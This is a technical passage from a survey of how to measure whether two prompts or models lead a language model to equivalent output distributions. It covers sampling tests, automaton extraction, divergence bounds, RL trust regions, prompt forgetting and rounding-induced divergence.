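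Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, compare actions instead of text. They give a model a request, such as scheduling a meeting, along with several tools that would all do the job, and record which one it chooses. With 20 such tasks and 50 samples of each, their test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. When they changed only the system prompt, their test reported a difference 7 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for Gao and colleagues' test and 53 percent for Zhu and colleagues' test.

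Wang and colleagues count these results as false alarms, since the model hadn't changed. For a comparison of prompts, most of them are probably correct detections, because the new system prompt changed the distribution over texts. It hardly affected which tool the model chose, so two prompts can be far apart when measured by their text but close when measured by a particular action. The tools in this study were interchangeable, though, so the result may not hold for system prompts that give the model a reason to prefer one of them.

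### First divergence and embeddings

A simple alternative is to generate one text from each prompt and find the first position where the texts differ. Under greedy decoding, this position is fixed for any pair of prompts. Under sampling, even texts generated from identical prompts usually diverge early. For example, with the toy distribution, two independent runs of the prompt "So long and thanks for" would differ at the first generated token about 67 percent of the time.

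Giving both runs the same random numbers reduces this noise, but only while the texts agree. *Entropy in Conversational AI* (2026), which compares chatbots with different histories, explains that even a small difference can put the two streams of random numbers out of step. It concludes that comparing single responses gives a "near-binary chaos detector rather than a distance", so it averages measurements of writing style over a batch of responses instead. It estimates how much of the difference is noise by comparing two halves of a batch, then subtracts that estimate.

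The position of the first divergence doesn't indicate how much the difference matters, because a late divergence may change the answer while an early one may change only the opening word.

Embedding-based distances address this by comparing meaning. A separate network turns each text into a vector, so texts with similar meanings have nearby vectors. The tester can compare the average vector for each prompt or use the vectors in an MMD test, as Wang and colleagues did in one of their baselines. A paraphrase then counts as a small change, but a wrong digit in a code may too. Comparing only the averages also ignores how much the replies vary. A prompt whose replies are half very formal and half very casual could have the same average as one whose replies are all in between.

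| Measure | What it compares | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence KL | Total log-ratio over texts from the first prompt | Token probabilities after both prompts | Outputs that are common only after the second prompt |
| Log-ratio per token | Average log-ratio over texts from both prompts | Token probabilities after both prompts | A single difference in a long text |
| MMD, Hamming kernel | Token frequencies at each position | Texts | How tokens at different positions go together |
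| MMD, one-hot kernel | Frequencies of whole texts | Texts, some of them repeated | Almost any difference, if no text repeats |
| First divergence | First position where two texts differ | One text from each prompt | Everything after that position |
| Embedding distance | Vectors that represent whole texts | Texts and a separate network | Details that barely affect the vectors |

### How many rollouts are enough

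All of these measures work only if the sampled texts include the ones on which the prompts differ. Suppose an AI agent deletes a file in one rollout in 1,000. The chance that 100 independent rollouts all miss the deletion is 0.999^100, or about 90 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, a tester needs 2,995 rollouts, the smallest n for which 0.999^n is at most 0.05. As a rule of thumb, the number required is 3 divided by the probability of the event, so an event with a probability of one in a million takes about three million rollouts.

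Comparing how often the event follows each prompt takes many more rollouts than seeing it once. If the agent deletes a file once in 1,000 rollouts after one prompt and twice in 1,000 after the other, a standard test of two proportions needs about 23,500 rollouts from each prompt to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level.

Rare branches also distort estimates of sequence KL. Suppose two prompts produce the same distribution except within a branch that has probability 0.001 under both, where texts have an average log-ratio of 50. The sequence KL is 0.001 × 50 = 0.05. With 100 rollouts, the standard estimate is usually exactly zero because no rollout enters the branch. If one does, the estimate is about 0.5, ten times too high.

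Amini and colleagues' estimate doesn't solve this problem. It would detect a difference in the probability of entering the branch, because that difference appears in the next-token distribution where the branch begins. But it computes divergences only at the prefixes that rollouts visit, so it misses differences further inside the branch if no rollout enters it.

### Starting from a chosen prefix

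Rege proves that some limit of this kind applies to every method that starts each rollout from the prompt, even one that records the full next-token distribution at every position. Suppose two models differ only at certain prefixes. After q rollouts, the total variation distance between what a tester would observe with one model and with the other is at most q times the probability that a single rollout reaches one of those prefixes. If that probability is 0.001, the distance after 100 rollouts is at most 0.1, so a tester who begins with even odds can identify the right model at most 55 percent of the time. The theorem also covers two prompts, since each can be treated as a separate model.

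A tester who can choose the prefix can add the first tokens of the branch to both prompts and sample from there, instead of waiting for a rollout to reach the branch. Then 100 rollouts give 100 examples from inside the branch, which would take about 100,000 rollouts from the start. Teacher forcing gives the probability of entering the branch, and by the chain rule this probability is the weight for the average log-ratio inside it. In the example above, the tester would find an average log-ratio near 50 inside the branch and multiply it by 0.001. Reporting both numbers is useful because the product alone, 0.05, makes a rare but drastic difference look negligible.

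Choosing prefixes can also help a tester find a branch that is not known in advance. In Rege's hidden-path example, each step has two possible tokens, and the right one has a probability of 0.6. Suppose the path has 40 steps and two such models differ only at the last one. A tester who always starts from the prompt needs at least 150 million rollouts to tell the models apart correctly two-thirds of the time. A tester who can choose prefixes samples the first token repeatedly, keeps the more common one, and does the same at each later position. By Rege's formula, about 9,600 single-token samples are enough to recover the whole path with the same reliability.

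This search works because each step helps the tester choose the next. If the model were uniform everywhere except at one secret 39-token prefix, the tester would have no clues and would have to search about 550 billion prefixes. Choosing prefixes therefore helps most when the tester already suspects where the problem is, for example in replies that begin by agreeing to delete a file.

Limited access to a model can also be an obstacle. With an open model, anyone can compute the probability of any text after any prompt. Rege notes that widely used commercial interfaces offer log probabilities for the tokens the model generates, but these cover only the sampled paths.

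## Approximate sameness and sameness of behaviour

Different prompts to a trained transformer almost never match exactly, so testers have to choose a tolerance, the largest distance between two prompts that they will ignore. But a tolerance doesn't sort prompts into classes, as the example of the three coins showed. If a model gives the token "yes" a probability of 0.50 after prompt a, 0.54 after prompt b and 0.58 after prompt c, then with a tolerance of 0.05, b matches both a and c, but a doesn't match c.

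If a and c count as equivalent because b links them, so do any two prompts joined by a chain of such links. Twenty-five steps of 0.04 lead from a probability of 0 to a probability of 1, so with enough prompts in between, all prompts would end up in one class. The alternative is to require every pair in a group to match, but then b could be grouped with either a or c.

This choice can change the result. Carrasco and colleagues describe an automaton with three states that write another token with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and otherwise stop. With a tolerance of 0.15, the 0.5 state can join either of the others. Grouping it with the 0.6 state leaves an automaton with two states. Grouping it with the 0.4 state leaves all three states, because the 0.4 and 0.5 states lead to different groups after the next token.

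Two prompts are called tolerant if their next-token distributions are within the tolerance of each other after every shared continuation. Tolerant prompts stay tolerant when the same token is appended to both. But the relation isn't transitive, so it isn't a congruence, which is an equivalence relation preserved by appending tokens. Exact continuation equivalence is a congruence.

Without transitivity, a model can be easy to approximate and still have prompts that fall into infinitely many groups. Suppose a model can only write "a" or stop. It writes another "a" with probability 0.4 if the number of a's so far is triangular (1, 3, 6, 10, 15, ...), and with probability 0.6 otherwise. A one-state automaton that always uses 0.5 is never off by more than 0.1. But the gaps between triangular numbers keep growing, so two prompts of different triangular lengths need different numbers of additional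 a's to reach the next 0.4. When the shorter prompt reaches it, the longer one is still at 0.6. With a tolerance of 0.15, this difference of 0.2 means that no two prompts of triangular length can share a group.

### Cells instead of a tolerance

*Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA* (2022) introduced a way to define approximate sameness that gives true equivalence classes. (PDFA are probabilistic deterministic finite automata, in which each state has its own next-token distribution.) The paper divides the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals. Two distributions share a cell if, for every token, both probabilities fall in the same interval. Two prompts are equivalent if their next-token distributions share a cell whenever the same continuation is added to both.

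This relation is transitive because sharing a cell is. It also survives appended tokens, for the same reason that exact continuation equivalence does.

Two prompts whose next-token distributions share a cell may still not be equivalent, because the distributions can fall in different cells after the same further tokens. *A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that divides probabilities into two intervals, below 1/2 and from 1/2 up. Two states of its automaton both stop with probability 10/16 and give the tokens 0 and 1 less than 1/2 each, so they share a cell. After a 0, the probability of stopping is 7/16 from one state and still 10/16 from the other. These values fall in different intervals, so the two states are not equivalent.

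Cells can separate prompts that have similar probabilities. With 20 intervals, each 0.05 wide, the probabilities of "yes" after b and c, 0.54 and 0.58, fall on opposite sides of 0.55. The probabilities after a and b, 0.50 and 0.54, share an interval, but every other token has to match as well. If "no" is the only other token, its probabilities after a, b and c are 0.50, 0.46 and 0.42, which are in three different intervals. All three prompts therefore end up in separate classes, although b is within 0.05 of both a and c.

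Two distributions in the same cell differ by less than 1/κ on any single token, or by at most 1/κ in the top interval, but they can still be far apart in total variation distance. Suppose two prompts each spread the next-token probability evenly over 500 tokens, with no tokens in common. Each probability is either 0 or 0.002, so with 20 intervals the distributions share a cell. But their total variation distance is 1, because one sampled token is always enough to identify the prompt that produced it.

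### Automata extracted from trained models

In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) extracted automata from recurrent networks using a tolerance on each token's probability. They grouped prefixes by clustering instead of using cells, to avoid the problem at cell borders.

The method builds a table with prefixes as rows and continuations as columns, and fills it with the network's probabilities. If adding a token to a prefix gives a row unlike any in the table, the algorithm adds that row. If two prefixes have matching rows, but adding the same token to both gives rows that don't match, it adds a column that separates them. It then builds an automaton from the groups of matching rows and compares the automaton with the network on sampled texts. If they disagree on a text, the algorithm adds new rows from that text and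 repeats the process.

For networks trained on three small artificial languages, the method recovered the original automata, with nine, five and four states. For seven of ten harder languages from a sequence-prediction competition, it stopped at a limit of 5,000 prefixes and returned automata with between 4,987 and 5,000 states, so it had merged almost nothing. In another case, a tolerance of 0.1 was so loose that the method accepted an automaton with a single state, whose most likely next token differed from the network's 38 percent of the time. With a tolerance of 0.05 and no filter on unlikely strings, the automaton had 152 states and its most likely next token differed 9 percent of the time.

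Mayr and colleagues generalised the method based on cells, so that researchers can choose what has to match after every continuation. They applied it to a recurrent network trained on 1,400 short sequences of human DNA, whose letters are A, C, G and T:

| What must match after every continuation | States in the automaton |
|---|---|
| The interval of each token's probability, with ten intervals | 811 |
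| The ranking of the tokens | 299 |
| The most probable token | 79 |
| Whether A and T together are at least as likely as C and G | 54 |

All four automata passed a check on sampled sequences. The last comparison fits the biology, because the sequences are rich in A and T. It also needs the fewest states.

A recurrent network trained on logs from a distributed file system, with 30 possible symbols, was harder to approximate with an automaton. With three intervals, the automaton had 660 states after about three hours and disagreed with the network on 3 percent of test logs. With five intervals, it had 3,014 states and disagreed on 80 percent. Using five intervals makes the comparison stricter in principle, but the algorithm ran out of time before finding most of the classes.

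*Analyzing Constrained LLM through PDFA-Learning* (Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) extracted automata from GPT-2, but only after restricting what it could write. In one experiment, GPT-2 could write only the digits of a number between 0 and 1. The researchers used 100 intervals, then drew 10,000 numbers from GPT-2 and 10,000 from the automaton, and standard statistical tests found no significant difference between the two samples. When they allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, some of the tests found a clear difference.

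In another experiment, GPT-2 had to complete "The man was trained in" with one of ten fields, and the researchers kept only the two most likely. These were medicine and engineering when the software put a space in front of each word before splitting it into tokens, and art and mathematics when it didn't. An extracted automaton therefore describes the model together with its tokenizer and the restrictions on its output. None of these experiments extracted an automaton for a language model writing freely.

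### Comparing behaviour instead of text

A behaviour map f avoids some of these difficulties by keeping only the feature of interest from each reply, such as its final answer, its meaning, or whether it completed a task. Two prompts are equivalent under f if they give the same distribution of outcomes. This is an equivalence relation, but testers who estimate the distributions from samples again need a tolerance. Prompts with success rates of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58 then raise the same problem as a, b and c.

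Outcomes can never be further apart than the texts they come from. Let P and Q be the distributions over texts after two prompts, and f(P) and f(Q) the resulting distributions over outcomes. Then

TV(f(P), f(Q)) ≤ TV(P, Q).

Any set of outcomes, such as "the task succeeded", has the same probability as the set of texts that lead to it. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set, so the distance over texts is at least as large as the distance over outcomes.

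If the texts are 0.03 apart, success rates can differ by at most three percentage points, however the tester defines success. If success rates differ by 20 points, the texts are at least 0.2 apart, which gives testers a lower limit on a distance they can't calculate directly. But similar outcomes don't imply similar texts. The repeat-or-toss prompts match when the tester looks only at which letter comes first, although ten tokens are enough to tell them apart almost every time.

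The inequality holds only if we apply the same rule to the replies from both prompts. Suppose a weak model answers "4" to both "What is 2 + 2?" and "What is 2 + 3?" The replies are identical, but only the first is correct. Correctness depends on the question as well as the reply, so checking it means applying a different rule to each prompt's replies.

### The same answer, then a follow-up

Two prompts that lead to the same answer can lead to different answers as soon as the conversation continues. For example, one user writes "A shop had 3 apples and bought 4 more. Reply with only the total", and another writes the same message with 5 and 2. A capable model will answer "7" to both. If each user then asks "How many did it have at first?", the answers will be "3" and "5". The distance between outcomes goes from about 0 to about 1 in one turn.

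This is consistent with the inequality, which covers only the texts the map takes as input. Those texts ended with the first reply, and the numbers in the original messages were still in the context.

Differences between the replies can also separate two prompts. One prompt might produce a bare "7" and another a page of working that ends in 7. The map assigns both replies the same answer, but "Check your second step" makes sense only after the page of working.

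So equivalence under a behaviour map is generally not a congruence. We can make it one by requiring the same distribution of outcomes after every possible follow-up. The proof that two prompts in the same cell stay in the same cell when we append the same tokens to both also works here, because the appended tokens and any later follow-up together form a single follow-up to the original conversation.

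However, this brings back the problem of tiny classes. A follow-up could be "Repeat my first message word for word", and a model that complies will give different answers to any two users whose first messages were worded differently. Testers therefore have to limit which follow-ups they consider. If they check single questions from a fixed list, they learn about the next turn but not the one after it.

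### Who decides what counts as the same

The map is obvious for a multiple-choice test, but someone has to choose it for an agent's actions. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort the steps of recorded runs into categories and merge labels with similar meanings. A second algorithm then combines histories whose later steps look alike, producing an automaton of the agent's behaviour. The case study used the same language model to run the agent and label its steps, with 20 recorded runs per task. A behaviour that occurs in one run in 20 has a 36 percent chance of being absent from all of them, so two histories that differ only in such a behaviour could easily end up in the same state.

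Coarse labels can make an agent's history look unimportant. *Taxi* (2026) sorts the steps of code-inspecting agents into 29 behaviours. Knowing an agent's current behaviour reduces the uncertainty about the next one from about 4.2 bits to 3.3, and also knowing the previous behaviour reduces it by at most another 0.02 bits. But 3.3 bits is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely options, so much of what determines the next step may be in details that the labels leave out, such as what the agent found in a file. Simplified descriptions can still be useful. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) uses automata built from recorded runs to predict failures and stop runs early.

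"Same meaning" is harder to define than "same answer", and researchers often use a second network to judge it. In *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025) gave models reworded versions of the same request and compared the replies by cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings). The average distance was 0.42 for GPT-3.5 and 0.64 for GPT-2 Large. These models are old, but this kind of judge has the same difficulties whichever model is tested.

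The judge's tolerance affects which prompts enter the study. Li and colleagues used manual review, syntax rules and an embedding threshold to check that their rewordings kept the original meaning. Yet their opening illustration pairs a request for "a brief explanation" of a scan with a request to "walk me through" it. A model that gives a longer reply to the second request may simply be following instructions.

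The choice of embedding network also matters. The three networks in the study ranked the models similarly but differed in which replies they placed far apart.

A threshold on cosine distance isn't transitive either. If the embeddings of three replies lie in one plane, each 25 degrees from the next, the neighbouring pairs have a distance of 0.09 and the outer pair has a distance of 0.36. With a threshold of 0.1, the judge counts both neighbouring pairs as the same, but not the outer pair. A judge that only compares pairs therefore doesn't assign each reply a single meaning, so it doesn't define a behaviour map. A judge that labels each reply does define one, but like any system of cells it can separate two replies that are nearly the same.

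Labels can also be wrong. If a judge gives the wrong verdict on 10 percent of replies at random, true success rates of 0.50 and 0.70 are measured as 0.50 and 0.66, so the prompts look more alike than they are. A judge that favours long replies could instead create a difference between two prompts with equal success rates. Even then, the measured difference can't exceed the distance between the texts, provided the judge sees only the replies and applies the same rule to both.

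## How one-step differences add up over a sequence

Two prompts can be within a small tolerance of each other at every step and still be far apart over a whole text, because the small differences add up. We can track the total by treating each prompt as a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that gives every possible action a probability in every situation. Here the situation is the text generated so far, w, and the action is the next token. Prompt a gives the policy p(· | aw), and prompt b gives p(· | bw).

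D(w) is the total variation distance between these two next-token distributions, and TV_T is the same distance between the two distributions over the first T tokens. If a text ends before T tokens, we can fill the remaining positions with the end-of-text token.

### Longer texts never bring two prompts closer

TV_T never falls as T grows. Total variation distance is the largest gap between any event's probabilities under the two prompts. Every event about the first T tokens, such as "the third token is x", is also an event about the first T + 1 tokens, and its probability under each prompt stays the same. Increasing T therefore only adds events to compare, so the largest gap can't shrink.

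If two prompts are 0.3 apart on the next token, they are therefore at least 0.3 apart over every longer text, so a difference at the first step rules out sequence equivalence at any length. If the prompts match at the first step, the lower bound is zero, and they can still diverge later. In the repeat-or-toss example, the distance grows from 0 to 0.998 within ten tokens.

### Two upper limits

An upper bound on TV_T requires information about later steps. Let ε be the largest value of D(w) over all continuations w the model could generate.

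We can generate a text from each prompt at the same time and choose the random draws so that the texts agree for as long as possible. This is called a coupling. If prompt a gives "yes" a probability of 0.50 and prompt b gives it 0.54, with "no" as the only alternative, both texts can get "yes" 50 percent of the time and "no" 46 percent of the time. They differ only in the remaining 4 percent, which is the distance between the distributions. Each text on its own still follows the probabilities given by its prompt.

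While the texts agree, they separate at the next step with a probability of at most ε. The chance that they separate somewhere in T steps is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T, which is never more than Tε. An event can have different probabilities after the two prompts only to the extent that the coupled texts differ, so

TV_T ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T ≤ Tε.

The other limit uses KL divergence. By the chain rule, sequence KL is a sum of average one-step divergences. If none of the one-step divergences exceeds δ, the sum is at most Tδ, and Pinsker's inequality gives

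TV_T ≤ √(Tδ/2).

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove both bounds and work through an example with 4,096 tokens, δ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.005. With these values of δ and ε, the bounds at several lengths are:

| Tokens T | Coupling bound Tε | Pinsker bound √(Tδ/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
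| 200 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4,096 | 20.5, capped at 1 | 0.45 |
| 20,000 | 100, capped at 1 | 1 |

Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so the coupling bound is uninformative from 200 tokens on. The Pinsker bound is still informative at 4,096 tokens, but it is loose, because the probability that a task succeeds could differ by up to 45 percentage points between the two prompts. Lowering that limit to 5 points would require a δ of about 0.0000012.

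Coin tosses show why the square root appears. A fair coin and a coin with a 0.505 chance of heads are 0.005 apart on one toss. Over 4,096 tosses, the second coin lands heads about 20 more times on average, but the count typically varies by about 32 by chance. The true distance between the two sequences of tosses is about 0.25. The KL divergence per toss is 0.00005, which gives a Pinsker bound of 0.32, close to the true distance.

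Now suppose that one prompt produces a certain rare token with probability 0.005 at every step and the other prompt never produces it. The one-step distance is again 0.005, but a single appearance of the token identifies the first prompt. Over 4,096 tokens, the first prompt will almost certainly produce it at least once, so the distance between the sequence distributions is within about a billionth of 1. This shows that ε alone cannot give a tighter upper bound than 1 − (1 − ε)^T. KL divergence distinguishes this case from the previous one, because here it is 0.005 per token in one direction and infinite in the other.

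### Small on average and large somewhere

ε and δ are maxima over every prefix the model could reach. Measuring the difference only at the prompt isn't enough to find them, since the largest difference may come after 50 tokens or 5,000. Under plain sampling, every string is reachable, so no one can check every prefix.

Averages are easier to estimate and are enough for some purposes. The proof by Li and colleagues also shows that TV_T is at most the sum of the one-step distances, each averaged over prefixes sampled after one of the prompts. Sequence KL is already a sum of averages. If these sums are small, the texts that the model writes without interruption after the two prompts have similar distributions.

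However, a small average doesn't limit the maximum. Li and colleagues give an example in which the one-step KL divergence is 1 at a single rare prefix with probability p and 0 everywhere else. Sequence KL is then p, which can be arbitrarily small, while the maximum stays at 1. With p = 0.001, the whole-text distance is at most 0.001, and a tester who samples from the start will probably conclude that the prompts are equivalent. But if a user's message or a file supplies the rare prefix, the two prompts lead to clearly different next-token distributions.

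### Trust regions in reinforcement learning

Much of the recent work on these bounds compares two versions of a model given the same prompt. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many answers, a scorer gives each one a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-reward answers more likely. The version being trained always differs slightly from the one that wrote the answers, because developers make several updates with the same batch and because the software that generates text doesn't compute exactly the same probabilities as the software that trains the model. Developers therefore limit how far apart the two versions can be, and call the permitted range a trust region.

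The restriction matters because training estimates the new policy's gain from the old policy's answers. The estimate treats each token separately and assumes that the new policy would reach the same prefixes as the old one. At position t, the error depends on the product of two distances. One is the difference between the policies at that token, which is at most ε. The other is the difference between the distributions over the prefixes before it, which is at most (t − 1)ε. Adding up the positions gives, for rewards between 0 and 1,

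error ≤ 2T(T − 1)ε².

At 4,096 tokens and ε = 0.005, this bound is 839. If only δ is known, ε can be as large as √(δ/2) by Pinsker's inequality, and the bound becomes T(T − 1)δ, or 1,677. Neither bound is useful when the reward can't exceed 1.

Li and colleagues reduce the bound to 24.7 by capping each distance at 1 and using Pinsker's inequality for the prefixes. If the whole-text distance is also known to be 0.05, the bound falls to 4.1. They call the resulting guarantee non-vacuous, but in this example it guarantees an improvement only if the predicted gain is more than 4.1, and no real gain can be larger than 1.

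The figure of 1,677 limits the error of a particular estimate and doesn't measure how differently two policies behave. Like success rates, and for the same reason, the average rewards themselves can differ by no more than the whole-text distance. That limit is 0.45 by the Pinsker bound, and 0.05 in the example where the distance is known. These two limits are the relevant figures for someone comparing two prompts.

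The thresholds that work in practice are far too loose for the theory to explain why they work. Li and colleagues' method discards an answer from training if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.05 kept training stable when they taught an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems, but with δ = 0.05, the Pinsker bound reaches 1 after 40 tokens. The guarantee also requires the limit to hold at every reachable prefix, while the method checks only the answers in the batch.

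The same experiments suggest that the maximum and the average both matter. Neither a looser threshold of 0.1 on the maximum nor a threshold of 0.002 on the average kept training stable on its own, but using both together did.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove one bound that uses the square of the maximum distance and another that uses the expected sum of the one-step distances. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) also describes the trust region as a limit on this expected sum. Using the sum avoids the factor of T², but a small sum can still include a few drastic one-step changes.

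Qi and colleagues found that such changes can ruin training. When they trained a small reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems with no trust region, its performance eventually collapsed. Training stayed stable when they blocked only the updates in which a token from a low-reward answer had already lost at least 0.5 of its probability. These were at most 0.5 percent of all updates. Blocking only drops of 0.8 or more did not keep training stable.

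### Do early tokens matter more?

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that a difference early in an answer does more harm than the same difference later, because it alters the prefix for more of the tokens. In the paper's version of the error bound, the difference at position t has a weight proportional to T − t, the number of tokens still to come.

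The method allows a difference up to 25 percent larger at the end of an answer than at the start. It also keeps a running total of the differences and tightens the limit on the next token when the prefix has already drifted. It had the best scores on competition mathematics in all four Qwen3 settings tested. On the largest model it scored 54.8 percent, against 49.2 percent for the next best method. In a separate test on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the researchers randomly shuffled the limits across positions. This version did worse, which supports the claim that the order matters, at least for training.

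Whether early differences between two prompts' next-token distributions matter more than late ones depends on the measure. Suppose the distributions are the same after every shared continuation except at one position, where they are 0.1 apart whatever came before. The distance between the distributions over whole texts is then exactly 0.1, wherever that position is. Early differences matter more if we count how many later tokens they can affect, but a task's success may depend on a late token, such as the last digit of an answer.

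### When the prompt's influence fades

Later text can also make the prompt matter less. Suppose a model with two tokens, x and y, repeats the previous token with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. Prompt a ends in x and prompt b ends in y. The first new token is x with probability 0.9 after a and 0.1 after b, so the one-step distance is 0.8.

The distance between the two prompts' distributions for a single token, ignoring the rest of the text, is multiplied by 0.8 at each later position. It is 0.64 at the second token, 0.11 at the tenth and 0.01 at the twentieth, so someone who sees only the twentieth token can do little better than guess which prompt was used.

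This is an example of contraction. The model here is a Markov chain, a process in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. Take any two states and measure the total variation distance between their next-state distributions. The largest such distance, c, is the Dobrushin coefficient. As *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) sets out, if P and Q are two distributions over the current state, and PK and QK are the distributions one step later, then

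TV(PK, QK) ≤ c × TV(P, Q).

After n steps the distance is at most c^n times its initial value, so the starting point's influence decays exponentially whenever c is below 1. *Exponential forgetting of smoothing distributions for pairwise Markov models* (2021) gives a simple way to check that c is below 1. If each next state has a minimum probability that holds from every current state, and these minimums add up to η, then c is at most 1 − η. In the example, both states give x and y at least 0.1 each, so η is 0.2 and c is 0.8. A chain that repeats its last token forever has c = 1, and its starting point's influence never fades.

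The distance over the whole text doesn't shrink as the text gets longer, and in the example it is 0.8 for every T. Only the first token depends directly on the prompt, and given the same first token, the rest of the text has the same distribution under both prompts. Later tokens therefore neither add nor remove evidence about the prompt. The repeat-or-toss prompts are the opposite case, because their distributions match at every single position but not over the whole text.

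### Do language models forget their prompts?

For a language model, the state has to include everything in the context window. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model this way, assuming that the oldest token drops out when the window is full. It proves that the distribution over window contents approaches the same limit whatever the prompt. A small demonstration model with a two-token vocabulary and a window of three tokens took about 300 steps to reach the limit at temperature 1 and about 30 at temperature 2. At temperature 0.2, it had not reached the limit after a million steps.

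The guaranteed speed of fading depends on the lowest probability of getting from one full window to another within a window's length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of only 1,000 tokens, there are about 10^4699 possible windows, so the lowest probability can't be more than one in 10^4699. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee any noticeable fading within a text that a computer could produce, though fading may happen much sooner than the theorem guarantees.

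Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, looks at how a transformer's attention spreads over a growing text. Two prompts of at most P tokens come before the same continuation, and the question is how far apart the next-token distributions are after t shared tokens. For common transformer designs with L layers, and provided that certain internal vectors never get too close to zero, the distance is at most a constant times

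P (ln t)^(L−1) / t

when t is large. The prompt always occupies the same number of positions while the text grows, and attention scores can't exceed a fixed size, so the prompt's share of attention must eventually shrink. Later tokens can pass on information that they took from the prompt, which is where the logarithms come from.

Xiang notes that these distances have an infinite sum, so the coupling route puts no limit on the total over a long text. The Pinsker route can give a finite limit. The proof limits the changes in the token scores, and KL divergence is about half the variance of those changes. If the changes shrink roughly as 1/t, the divergence shrinks roughly as 1/t², which has a finite sum. Under the theorem's assumptions, two prompts followed by a long enough shared text must therefore lead to nearly the same distribution over everything that comes afterwards.

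In a trained model with 160 million parameters, however, the bound becomes informative only when the text is well over ten million times as long as the prompt, which is far longer than any real conversation. In trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, measured differences between internal states mostly shrank in proportion to between t^(−0.55) and t^(−0.7), so ten times as much text reduced them to about a quarter of their size. The shrinking slowed at later positions in the Qwen models, so extrapolating is risky. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, also found that a prompt's effect on token probabilities shrank over 100 tokens of a poem, though the amount varied by model.

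Xiang's shared texts were Wikipedia passages unrelated to the prompts, so they show what happens when the text, unlike an instruction such as "now write the code", doesn't refer back to the prompt. When the model writes its own text, the prompt also influences later words indirectly, through the words already generated. A reply that starts in French will usually continue in French even if the original request has almost no direct effect any more.

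### What next-token training guarantees over longer spans

Cao and Vempala (2025) prove in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that training a model only to predict the next token can make its longer outputs hard to tell from the training data. This might suggest that agreement on the next token leads to agreement over many tokens. They measure the difference with distinguishers, yes-or-no tests applied to a prefix and the k tokens after it. A test might check whether a sum is right or whether brackets match. A distinguisher's advantage is the difference between how often it returns "yes" for the model's k tokens and for the real ones, averaged over prefixes from the training distribution.

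The Pinsker bound already limits the advantage of every such test of k tokens to at most √(kκ/2), where κ is the average per-token KL divergence from the data to the model. This is the earlier formula with an average in place of the maximum, which is possible because the advantage is itself an average over prefixes. But with κ = 0.1, the limit reaches 1 at 20 tokens.

Cao and Vempala get a stronger result by restricting the tests. The model and the test must both be recurrent neural networks, and the test can't exceed a given size or running time. If a test has advantage α, then making the blocks of k tokens that it associates with the model less likely lowers the model's average next-token loss by at least α²/(4k). A moderately larger network can make this correction. So if training a network of that larger size to its lowest possible loss lowers the loss by less than α²/(4k), no permitted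 test has an advantage as large as α.

The loss can't keep falling by that amount forever, so most network sizes in a suitable range will work. The size needed grows only polynomially with k, the size of the test and the inverse of the permitted advantage, and it doesn't depend on the document's length.

The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest loss available to a network of a given size, which ordinary training may not do. The network's running time can also grow exponentially with k. Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some data. For example, if documents consist of large numbers followed by their prime factors, a small test can check the factors by multiplying them, but no one knows a fast way for a model to find them.

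The theorem compares the model with its training data after the same prefix, so, like the earlier result about two models, it doesn't cover one model given two different prompts. A perfect model of the data would continue "The code is 7294" and "The code is 7295" differently, because real documents containing those sentences continue differently.

If real text continues two prompts in the same way, a model that imitates real text should do so too, provided the prompts are typical prefixes. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for every pair of prompts, because the advantage is an average over all prefixes. If two particular prompts each account for one training prefix in a million, the model could be completely wrong after both, and the average would change by at most two millionths.

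## Where and how often long generations separate

Researchers can use rounding errors to measure how often small one-step differences lead to different texts. They run the same prompt through the same model twice and change only how the hardware does the arithmetic. After any shared continuation, the two runs have nearly the same next-token distribution, as do two prompts that match within a small tolerance.

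### Rounding errors and greedy text

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, and how they group them may depend on the chip and on how many requests they are handling at once. Language models often run in bfloat16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. Token scores between 16 and 32 are therefore rounded to multiples of 0.125 in this format.

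Khan and Kumar R (2026) measured how often these differences change greedy outputs in *Vega-Fafnir*. They gave Qwen3-0.6B 150 arithmetic and science questions and generated up to 128 tokens for each. Their reference run computed one token at a time. Another run used speculative decoding, a common speed-up in which the software guesses several tokens and the model checks them in a single pass. The two runs would give identical outputs in exact arithmetic, but in bfloat16, 32 percent of the outputs differed by token 64 and 60 percent by token 128. Adding blank tokens in front of the prompts changed 68 percent of outputs, and running four prompts together changed 69 percent. Repeating the reference run on 60 of the prompts changed nothing, so the differences weren't simply random.

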